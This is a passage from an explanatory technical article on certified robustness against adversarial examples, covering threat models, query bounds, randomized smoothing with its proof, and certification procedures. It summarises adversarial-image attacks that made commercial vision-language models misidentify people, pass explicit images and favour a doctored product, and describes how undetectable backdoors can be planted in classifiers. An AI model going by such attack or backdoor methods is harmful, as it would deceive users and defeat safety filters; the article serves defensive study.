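# Certified robustness and query-bounded security against adversarial attacks

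## What the two guarantees promise

A machine-learning classifier assigns an input, such as an image, a message or a file, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers that handle ordinary inputs well can be made to choose the wrong class by a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, a weakness researchers have studied for more than a decade. The change is called a perturbation, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. Two kinds of mathematical guarantee address this weakness. Certified robustness rests on a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the output for a given input. Query-bounded security rests on a proof that an attacker who can submit only a limited number of inputs to the system will probably fail to find a harmful perturbation, even if one exists.

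*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the best-known example of an adversarial attack, in which noise too faint for a person to see makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. Much newer systems have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used a 2016 technique to attack commercial models that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get the models to misidentify people or let explicit images through, and success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They also altered a photograph of a $50 watch, and every model they tested then recommended that watch over a $440 one.

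### How large a change, and by what measure

The change must be limited, because a classifier should give a different class when an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers usually set the limit with a norm, a formula that computes a single size from the changes δ₁, …, δ_d to an input's d numbers. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. Researchers can also count how many of the numbers changed. Counting suits text and files, where the natural unit is an edit to a character, a word or a byte.

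These measures permit very different changes to an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on this scale, an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by 8 levels at once, but a guarantee for that limit does not cover a single pixel that goes from black to white. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing all of them by 8 levels amounts to an ℓ2 size of about 12, so a guarantee for ℓ2 size 1.0 does not cover that change.

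None of these limits covers everything an attacker might do to a picture. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness within a norm limit as necessary but not sufficient for security, and describes even this narrow problem as largely unsolved.

### What the attacker knows and may spend

A threat model states what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they can use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's full description, including its weights, and can directly calculate which small changes to an input push the output towards an error. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Each submitted input, together with its output, is called a query.

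Black-box attackers differ in how much access they have. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) defined separate attackers for services that cap the number of queries, return only part of the model's output, or return only a label. They then broke Google's commercial image-recognition service despite such restrictions. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) place black-box and white-box attackers at the two ends of one scale. With enough queries, an attacker who starts without access to the weights learns the whole function. In practice, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports, earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries per input.

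A black-box attacker may still know a great deal. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the weights of the commercial models, but they computed their perturbations using the weights of public image encoders, and those perturbations also worked on the commercial models.

### Why tested defences gave way to proofs

For years, the usual evidence for a defence was that known attacks failed against it. Accuracy under particular attacks is called empirical robustness, and Cohen and colleagues note that it shows at most that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the resulting contest between attackers and defenders. Training on adversarial examples stopped single-step attacks, so attackers used several steps. Defenders responded with defensive distillation, which attackers also broke.

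Researchers tried to improve how defences were tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for defences to withstand future attacks within their threat model as well as existing ones. It also called for testing with adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks of their own, although no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

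An attack that misses some adversarial examples makes a model look better than it is, so accuracy under attack can only overstate the model's true robust accuracy. Adversarial training, the most successful empirical defence, has the same problem. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that its search for the worst perturbation is approximate, so the training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the result. It can only understate the true robust accuracy, which therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

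### The two statements

Take a classifier f and an input x. A certificate with radius r is a proof of the following:

$$\text{for every perturbation } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le r:\quad f(x+\delta) = f(x).$$

The certified guarantee covers every perturbation δ within radius r and does not depend on the attacker. Having the model's weights, a rented data centre or a billion queries doesn't help an attacker, because no harmful δ exists within that radius.

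A certificate does not cover larger perturbations or other kinds of change, such as rotating the image. It also does not show that f(x) was right in the first place. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate only ensures that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues conclude that an adversarial example can itself be certified.

A query bound has a different shape:

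$$\text{for every attacker } A \text{ making at most } q \text{ queries}:\quad \Pr[A \text{ finds a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|\le r \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)] \le \beta.$$

The query-bounded guarantee covers every attacker within the query limit, but it allows any number of adversarial examples to exist. By default, it places no limit on the attacker's computing power. In Głuch and Urbanke's version, the attacker also knows the task and the learning algorithm, and lacks only the training data and any random choices made in training.

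The query bound depends on the attacker lacking this knowledge. Suppose f is fixed and some δ* fools it. "Every attacker" then includes one who outputs δ* without making any queries and succeeds with certainty. A bound below 1 is therefore possible only if the probability is taken over something hidden from the attacker, so that f could be any of many classifiers. Głuch and Urbanke similarly point out that an attacker with the training data and a deterministic learning algorithm could rebuild the classifier without querying it. A query bound therefore holds only while the hidden information stays secret, which a certificate does not require.

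For the same input and the same r, a certificate is stronger than a query bound because it implies a query bound with β = 0 for every q. Some certificates have a small chance of error, including those from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. A query bound does not imply a certificate.

### One flaw among a million

Suppose a filter blocks a forbidden file, and an attacker may alter the file in any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. The filter blocks every altered version except one, which is chosen uniformly at random, and returns only yes or no.

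No certificate can hold over the whole allowed set, because the flaw makes the statement to be proved false. Until the attacker hits the flaw, every query returns "blocked", which only rules out the version tried, so an adaptive search does no better than a list drawn up in advance. After q different queries, the chance of having found the flaw is q/2²⁰, which is 0.95% for 10,000 queries. One untested guess at the end adds about one in a million. An even chance takes 524,288 queries, but an attacker who can read the flaw's location from the weights needs none.

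The same arithmetic explains how a broken defence can pass its tests. A team that tried 10,000 alterations would have a 99% chance of finding no successful attack.

Each condition in the example matters. If a hundred attackers divide the list among themselves, 10,000 queries each give them a 95% chance together. If the attacker can study a similar filter and narrow the candidates to a thousand, a thousand queries are enough. The restriction to yes-or-no answers matters most. If each alteration consisted of twenty binary choices and the filter returned the number that agree with the flaw, the attacker could settle the choices one at a time in about twenty queries.

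Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) constructed something close to this filter in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They show how a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden mechanism in any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can change any input slightly and obtain the output of their choice. A person without the key cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and doctored models differ, even if they can query both. This protection depends on a cryptographic assumption and on limits to computing power, whereas the counting argument for the filter depends on neither.

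For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor even from someone who reads the weights. They observe that if the same could be done for a robust training method, it would produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, but which no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. An efficient procedure that certified the robust classifier and correctly withheld certificates from the backdoored one would be such a test, so no such procedure could exist for that training method.

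### A sound certificate and an easy attack

The opposite case, in which a certificate is valid but an attacker can still succeed within a few queries, needs no cryptography. Suppose a classifier reads ten numerical features and approves an input when one particular feature passes a threshold. If the input falls short by 0.55, no perturbation of ℓ2 size 0.5 can get it approved, so a certificate with radius 0.5 is valid. But an attacker who knows the design, though not which feature counts, can raise each feature by 0.6 in turn, and one of the ten queries must succeed. Cohen and colleagues point out that for any linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is the exact safe radius, and some perturbation just beyond it changes the class.

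A certificate at 0.5 therefore gives no reason to expect that an attack at 0.6 will be difficult. For an attacker allowed 0.6, the chance of success here grows as q/10, compared with q/2²⁰ for the hidden-flaw filter.

A proof can also guarantee that an attack will succeed. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) give an algorithm that trains a stand-in model on the target's answers, attacks the stand-in with full access to it, and tries the result on the target. After each failure, it adds the new answer to the training data and shrinks the region it searches. They prove that it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, provided the stand-in matches the target on the queried points by a clear margin. The counting argument for the hidden flaw applies to every algorithm, including this one, so for such a filter either the assumptions fail or the fixed number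 of rounds is enormous.

### Exact and conservative certification

The owner of that filter could find the flaw by running all 1,048,576 alterations, which would take an afternoon at most for a small model. This is the crudest form of exact certification. An exact method proves either that no perturbation within the radius changes the output or that one does. Images have far too many possible alterations to try them all, since an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of 150,528 values. More efficient exact methods exist, and Anderson and colleagues cite one that reached networks of 100,000 neurons. But the general problem for neural networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as networks grow.

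Most practical methods are conservative. They enclose all the outputs that the permitted perturbations could produce in a larger, simpler set, and check whether every point in that set gives the same class. If so, the certificate is sound. If not, the method gives no certificate, which can happen because an adversarial example exists or only because the enclosing set is too loose.

A bound on the model's sensitivity works similarly. In the ℓ2 case that Brau and colleagues describe, the certified radius is the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2 times L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. With a gap of 2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.41. If the only available estimate of L is a pessimistic 10, the radius drops to 0.14 even though the classifier is the same, so a small radius may reflect either a fragile model or a weak proof.

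### One input or an average over many

The discussion so far concerned a single input x, but most published figures are averages over a collection of inputs. Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, for a model that classifies 67% correctly without any attack. This average doesn't show whether the guarantee holds for a particular photograph. For that, a user needs the radius at that photograph, which a certifiable model can supply along with its answer. Cullen and colleagues describe a stricter, global guarantee, under which the model gives any two inputs within the stated distance of each other the same class or abstains on at least one of them.

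Averages are more misleading for query bounds. Głuch and Urbanke judge an attacker by the share of all inputs on which the attack works, and they mention the number of queries needed for one given input as a separate question. The answers can differ sharply, because an average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of working on any input, or that the first query always works on one input in a hundred and no query ever works on the rest. In the second case, an attacker who is free to choose the input will look for a vulnerable one.

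## Computing a certificate by randomized smoothing

The certification methods described so far analyse the network itself, and the analysis becomes slower or looser as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. An operator adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common class. The share of copies assigned to that class determines a radius around the input within which no perturbation can change the result. Cohen and colleagues proved the formula for that radius in 2019, and it is still standard.

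### The smoothed classifier

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that assigns inputs to classes. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often gives when every number in the input receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr[f(x+\varepsilon)=c], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may remain easy to fool, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to deploy g instead of f. The smoothed classifier is useful only if f can classify noisy inputs, which usually means training f on noisy images.

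The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 norm of about 97, while the certified radii at that noise level are below 1. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 along each. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.1 therefore moves the cloud of noisy copies by less than half a standard deviation along one direction. The clouds before and after the attack overlap heavily, so f receives nearly the same mixture of inputs.

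### The theorem

Suppose that f gives class A to the noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and gives each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A ≥ p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g(x+δ) = A for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A vote of 50% gives a radius of zero, 84% gives about σ, 97.7% gives about 2σ, and 99.9% gives 3.09σ.

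The theorem holds for any f, and the formula has no term for the network's size, architecture or smoothness. The radius is proportional to σ, but an operator can't enlarge it indefinitely by adding noise, because more noise also makes f's predictions less consistent, which lowers p_A.

### Proof for two classes

Fix a perturbation δ. Let X be x plus Gaussian noise, and let Y be x + δ plus noise from the same distribution, so the distributions of X and Y differ only by a shift of δ. All we know about f is that it assigns class A to X with probability at least p_A. The attack fails if f assigns class A to Y with probability greater than 1/2. The proof considers the classifier that meets the condition on X but is least likely to assign class A to Y, and determines when even that classifier does so with probability greater than 1/2.

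The worst f gives class A to points that are common in the X cloud but rare in the Y cloud. At a point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The points with the lowest ratios therefore fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

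$$H = \{z : \delta\cdot(z-x) \le \sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\}.$$

Since δ·(X − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, X lies inside this boundary of H with probability exactly p_A.

Now take any other f that meets the condition, and let S be the region where it gives class A. S holds at least as much of the X cloud as H does. Remove the part they share, and what remains of S still holds at least as much of the X cloud as what remains of H. Outside H the density ratio is above some constant t, and inside H it is at most t. Hence

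$$\Pr[Y\in S\setminus H] \ \ge\ t\Pr[X\in S\setminus H] \ \ge\ t\Pr[X\in H\setminus S] \ \ge\ \Pr[Y\in H\setminus S].$$

Adding the shared part back to both ends gives Pr[Y ∈ S] ≥ Pr[Y ∈ H], so no f does worse than the half-space. This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

It remains to calculate how much of the Y cloud lies in H. The quantity δ·(Y − x) has mean ‖δ‖² and standard deviation σ‖δ‖, which gives

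$$\Pr[Y\in H] = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the theorem for two classes. For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, a perturbation of size 0.5 can lower the vote for A to 84% at worst, and one of size 1.0 can lower it to 50%.

With more than two classes, the same argument applied on the opposite side of x shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds this value, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula. The formula has a factor of one half because a single perturbation can lower A's share and raise the runner-up's at the same time.

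The last display also shows that, on the Φ⁻¹ scale, the vote for a class changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ. Two other groups published this more general statement in 2019. It is similar to the sensitivity bounds described earlier. The limit L in those bounds is hard to estimate well for an ordinary network, but smoothing fixes it at 1/σ for any network.

### In what sense the radius is the best possible

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, given that they sum to at most 1. The half-space classifier has the required vote shares at x, and any perturbation along δ that is larger than the certified radius changes its smoothed answer. Someone who knows only the vote shares cannot rule out that f is this classifier.

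If f is a half-space, the certificate is exact. In an earlier example, an input fell 0.55 short of a linear threshold. With σ = 0.5, Φ(0.55/0.5) = 86.4% of its noisy copies stay on the same side, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Smoothing also leaves every answer of a two-class linear classifier unchanged.

For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much too small. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case in one dimension. With σ = 1, suppose f gives class B between about −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, f gives class A to about 54% of noisy copies, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But noisy copies fall in the class B interval most often when x = 0, so A has a larger majority at every other point. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and its true radius is infinite.

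Extra information about f can close some of this gap. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure how f votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out many classifiers that fit the first vote. They prove that with two classes, a suitable second distribution is always enough to certify the true radius. However, it has to cover exactly the region where f outputs one of the classes, and nobody can map that region for a large network. Their practical version draws the second sample from noise restricted to a small ball. In their experiments, it certified consistently larger radii than the standard method at 100,000 samples.

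### Two earlier, looser bounds

Two earlier groups had certified the same smoothed classifier with smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) used differential privacy, a theory of how much noise hides a change in the data. Its standard result for Gaussian noise limits how much any outcome's probability can change between two inputs that are δ apart. The probability at one input is at most e^β times the probability at the other, plus a small γ, where β and γ satisfy σ² = 2‖δ‖² ln(1.25/γ)/β². Applying this limit to both classes shows that A stays ahead if

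$$p_A > e^{2\beta}p_B + \gamma(1+e^{\beta}).$$

They then choose the β that gives the largest radius. The standard result requires β to be at most 1, so their formula limits the radius to about 0.57σ, even if the vote is unanimous.

Bai Li and colleagues (2018) used the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. For two Gaussian distributions with centres δ apart, the divergence of order λ is λ‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Passing both distributions through f cannot increase this divergence. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence between two votes at which the leading class can change, so any δ that produces a smaller divergence is safe.

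For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the privacy argument gives a certified radius of about 0.55σ, the Rényi argument about 1.9σ and the half-space argument 2.33σ. The first two give smaller radii because they summarise the difference between the clouds in one or two numbers, whereas the half-space argument uses the density ratio at every point. Cullen and colleagues also rank the half-space argument best of the three.

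The divergence approach is still useful where the density ratio is too complicated to handle. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider attackers who alter training examples as well as the input. Their defence trains on random subsets of noisy data, so the relevant distribution is a mixture with very many components. A Neyman-Pearson argument would have to be derived by hand for each combination of noise and attack. With divergences, one can bound each component separately and then combine the bounds by general rules.

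### Estimating the vote: CERTIFY

The theorem needs p_A, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run n₀ noisy copies of the input through f and take the most common class as a guess at A. They used n₀ = 100.
2. Run n fresh noisy copies and count how many get that class. They used n = 100,000.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α. They used α = 0.001.
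4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The selection and estimation samples must be separate. The class that leads in a sample may lead partly by luck, which would inflate a bound calculated from the same votes. Selecting the wrong class does little harm, because that class will rarely get more than half of the fresh votes, so CERTIFY will usually abstain.

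The lower bound in the third step is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of the n votes agree, it is the value of p at which k or more agreeing votes would occur with probability α. Any smaller p would make that many agreeing votes even less likely. The calculation involves no approximation, unlike the usual "plus or minus" margin based on a normal curve. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two samples and bound to perceptual hashes, the short fingerprints that services use to recognise altered copies of known images.

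CERTIFY also simplifies the formula by setting p_B to 1 minus the lower bound on p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one other class. This can make the certified radius smaller than necessary. If A has 70% of the vote and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.90σ and the simplified one only 0.52σ. If A leads with 45%, the full formula may still give a positive radius, but CERTIFY abstains. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because they found that most of the remaining votes usually did go to a single runner-up.

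When CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, the smoothed classifier predicts that class for every point within that radius of the input, except with probability at most α. The α accounts only for error from the random sampling of noise.

### A worked example and the ceiling on the radius

If σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the Clopper-Pearson bound on p_A is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16, so the uncertainty from sampling reduces the radius only slightly. CERTIFY would abstain if the class got fewer than about 50,490 votes.

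With fewer samples, the same 99% agreement certifies less. There is also a ceiling that no input can exceed. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would sweep all n votes with probability α. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

The table gives both radii for α = 0.001.

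| Samples n | Ceiling, all votes agree | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 0.5, 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.15 |

The ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same class and so has an infinite true radius. It also rises very slowly with the number of votes. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, 5σ takes 24 million and 6σ takes 7 billion. An operator who needs a much larger radius must therefore raise σ and find a base classifier that stays accurate under the extra noise.

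For an input with 99% agreement, 10,000 samples certify about 96% of the radius that 100,000 samples do. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives a general rule for this trade-off between sample count and radius by approximating the lower bound with a normal curve. Under this approximation, the gap between the observed share and the lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The approximation is useful for choosing n in advance, but the certificate still needs an exact bound such as Clopper-Pearson.

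### Answering without a certificate: PREDICT

A deployed system may need only the answer g(x), without a radius. Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure provides this with less computation. It classifies n noisy copies of x and compares the two classes with the most votes. If those classes were equally likely, their votes would split like fair coin tosses. PREDICT returns the leading class if coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains.

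With α = 0.001 and 100 votes shared between two classes, PREDICT returns the leading class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34. The leading class doesn't need a majority. If it has 45 votes, the runner-up has 15 and the rest are scattered, PREDICT returns it, whereas CERTIFY would abstain at the same proportions. Each call to PREDICT has at most probability α of returning a class other than g(x), so an attacker who can call it repeatedly has more chances of getting an error.

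On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per image, classified 65% of the images correctly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 samples, it took 15 seconds per image, classified 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. The smoothed classifier would have misclassified most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 samples.

PREDICT can abstain even within the radius certified for g. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this by pushing the vote close to a tie. In the worked example, where the radius was about 1.15, a perturbation of size 1.0 can lower the vote for the correct class from 98.9% to about 61% if f is the worst-case half-space. The smoothed classifier still returns the correct class, but PREDICT would abstain about 85% of the time with 100 samples and almost never with 1,000. A filter that lets inputs through when PREDICT abstains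 would therefore be open to attack inside its certified radius.

### The 2019 results on ImageNet

In 2019, no other certified method had worked on full-resolution ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues trained a 50-layer network at each of three noise levels and ran CERTIFY on 500 test images. The table gives the certified accuracy, in per cent, at each ℓ2 radius. The radius 0 column gives the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

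| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

The best noise level rises with the required radius, from σ = 0.25 at radius 0.5 to σ = 0.50 at radius 1.0 and σ = 1.00 at radius 3.0. Using σ = 1.00 instead of σ = 0.25 lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points, and still yields certificates at radius 3.0 for only about one image in eight.

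The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With 100,000 samples, the largest possible radius is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.50, so no image can reach the next column even if f classifies every noisy copy correctly. With only 500 images, each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Accounting for possible false certificates would lower the 49% at radius 0.5 by only about one point.

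Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a consumer graphics card, because CERTIFY runs the network 100,100 times. At that rate, all 50,000 images in the validation set would have taken about 64 days. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten classes, each certificate took 15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues could compare smoothing with other certified defences on this dataset. With the same small network, smoothing certified more images than the strongest of these defences at all but the smallest radii.

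### Cutting the cost of sampling

Many operators only need to know whether an input is safe at one radius fixed in advance, which is often much easier to determine than the largest certifiable radius. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p_A to be above Φ(1), or 84.1%. If an input's true p_A is 99%, very few votes are enough to show that it exceeds this threshold, so counting 100,000 is unnecessary.

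*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses this in a multi-stage procedure that starts with a small sample. The procedure certifies the radius if the sample's lower bound is high enough, and stops if an upper bound indicates that certification is unlikely to succeed. Otherwise it draws a much larger fresh sample. Each stage adds a chance of error, so a procedure with s stages uses α/s in each one to keep the overall error rate at α. In the example, 99 agreeing votes out of the first 100 give a lower bound of about 90% even with α halved for two stages, so the procedure finishes at the first stage.

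A more flexible approach checks after every vote. An ordinary confidence bound does not allow this, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment raises the error rate above α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead uses confidence sequences, series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so sampling can stop at any point. On CIFAR-10, deciding whether an input was safe at radius 0.5 took 531 samples on average, compared with 1,976 for the staged procedure. At radius 2 it took 2,130, compared with 4,623. These savings depend on having a threshold to compare p_A with. Estimating p_A to within an interval of width 0.01 takes about 200,000 samples with the same method.

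*RRISE* (2026) lists two further ways to reduce computation. Some methods use fewer samples for easy inputs and more for ambiguous ones. Others reuse information from an earlier certification when the operator has changed the network only slightly. All of these methods still count real votes by the base classifier, so they can keep the original guarantee.

### Laplace-bridged smoothing

A more radical approach replaces most of the votes with a calculation. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once on the clean input and calculate how its internal features would respond to a very small change in that input. They assume this response is linear and use it to estimate how Gaussian noise on the input would spread the class scores. The estimate is an approximate Gaussian distribution over the scores, which also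 includes some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

A formula called the Laplace bridge then converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. Drawing from it takes little compute, because each draw is one number per class and does not require running the network. The method draws 100,000 sets of probabilities, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound and the radius formula as CERTIFY does.

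Lin and colleagues report that their method certifies images much faster than standard smoothing. On a data-centre graphics card, it took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8, and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4. They also report higher certified accuracy without training on noisy images. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, their figure is 75.2%, compared with 21.8% for standard smoothing of a network trained on noise.

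The accuracy figures do not show that the certificates are better in the sense of the 2019 theorem. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts only for the error from drawing a finite number of samples from the Dirichlet distribution, not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian model of the scores when the scores vary little, but their bound contains an unspecified constant and is not used to compute the radius. The straight-line approximation also assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28.

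The paper's own comparison suggests that the difference is large. For networks trained without noise, standard smoothing certified only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, meaning the correct class provably won a majority of the real noisy votes on those images. The figure reported for the Laplace-bridged method is 85.4%. The two figures cannot both describe how the same kind of network votes under noise, and only the first comes from running the network on noisy images. The new method may well classify clean images accurately, but its answers come from a different classifier, to which the theorem does not apply.

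The same comparison includes the confidence-sequence method, which still samples real votes and keeps the guarantee intact. It took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, making it about eight and five times faster than standard smoothing, respectively. For networks trained on noisy images, its certified accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of standard smoothing at every radius.

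## Getting certificates large enough to use

With the 2019 method, a smoothed ImageNet classifier reached 37% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0. The radius formula cannot be improved for a given vote share, so a larger certificate requires a higher vote share p_A or a better choice of noise level σ. Researchers have raised p_A by improving the base classifier, and have tried to fit σ to each input. Others calculate bounds on the network's output directly instead of sampling.

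### Training the base classifier

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same σ as for certification. This teaches the network to recognise typical noisy images, but it does not give extra weight to images near a decision boundary, where the network is most likely to misclassify noisy copies.

Salman and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. For each training image, they draw several noise samples and average the network's scores for the correct class. They then take a few gradient steps, within a small ℓ2 ball, towards the perturbation that lowers this average most, and train the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This moves the decision boundary away from the training images, so more noisy copies of each image fall on the correct side.

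If this attack is weak, the network may train badly and get small radii, but the radii are still valid because CERTIFY computes them from the trained network's actual votes. By contrast, when adversarial training is the only defence, a weak attack during training can leave weaknesses that nobody notices.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists published results on CIFAR-10. Training on noise alone gives 43% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0. Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier gives 63.4% and 39.6%. Two methods that don't use adversarial attacks in training come close at radius 1.0. MACER, which trains the network to increase the certified radius directly, reaches 38%. Consistency training, which penalises the network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of one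 image, reaches 37.8%.

### Putting a diffusion model before the classifier

All these methods require training a classifier on noisy images. However, the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so f can consist of two networks in sequence, one that removes the noise and one that classifies the result. The second can be an ordinary classifier never trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues tried this in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose. They reached 41% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, slightly less than with a classifier trained on noisy images.

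Carlini and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Developers train such a model by mixing images with noise and having it predict the noise. At step t of the mixing process, an image x becomes

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

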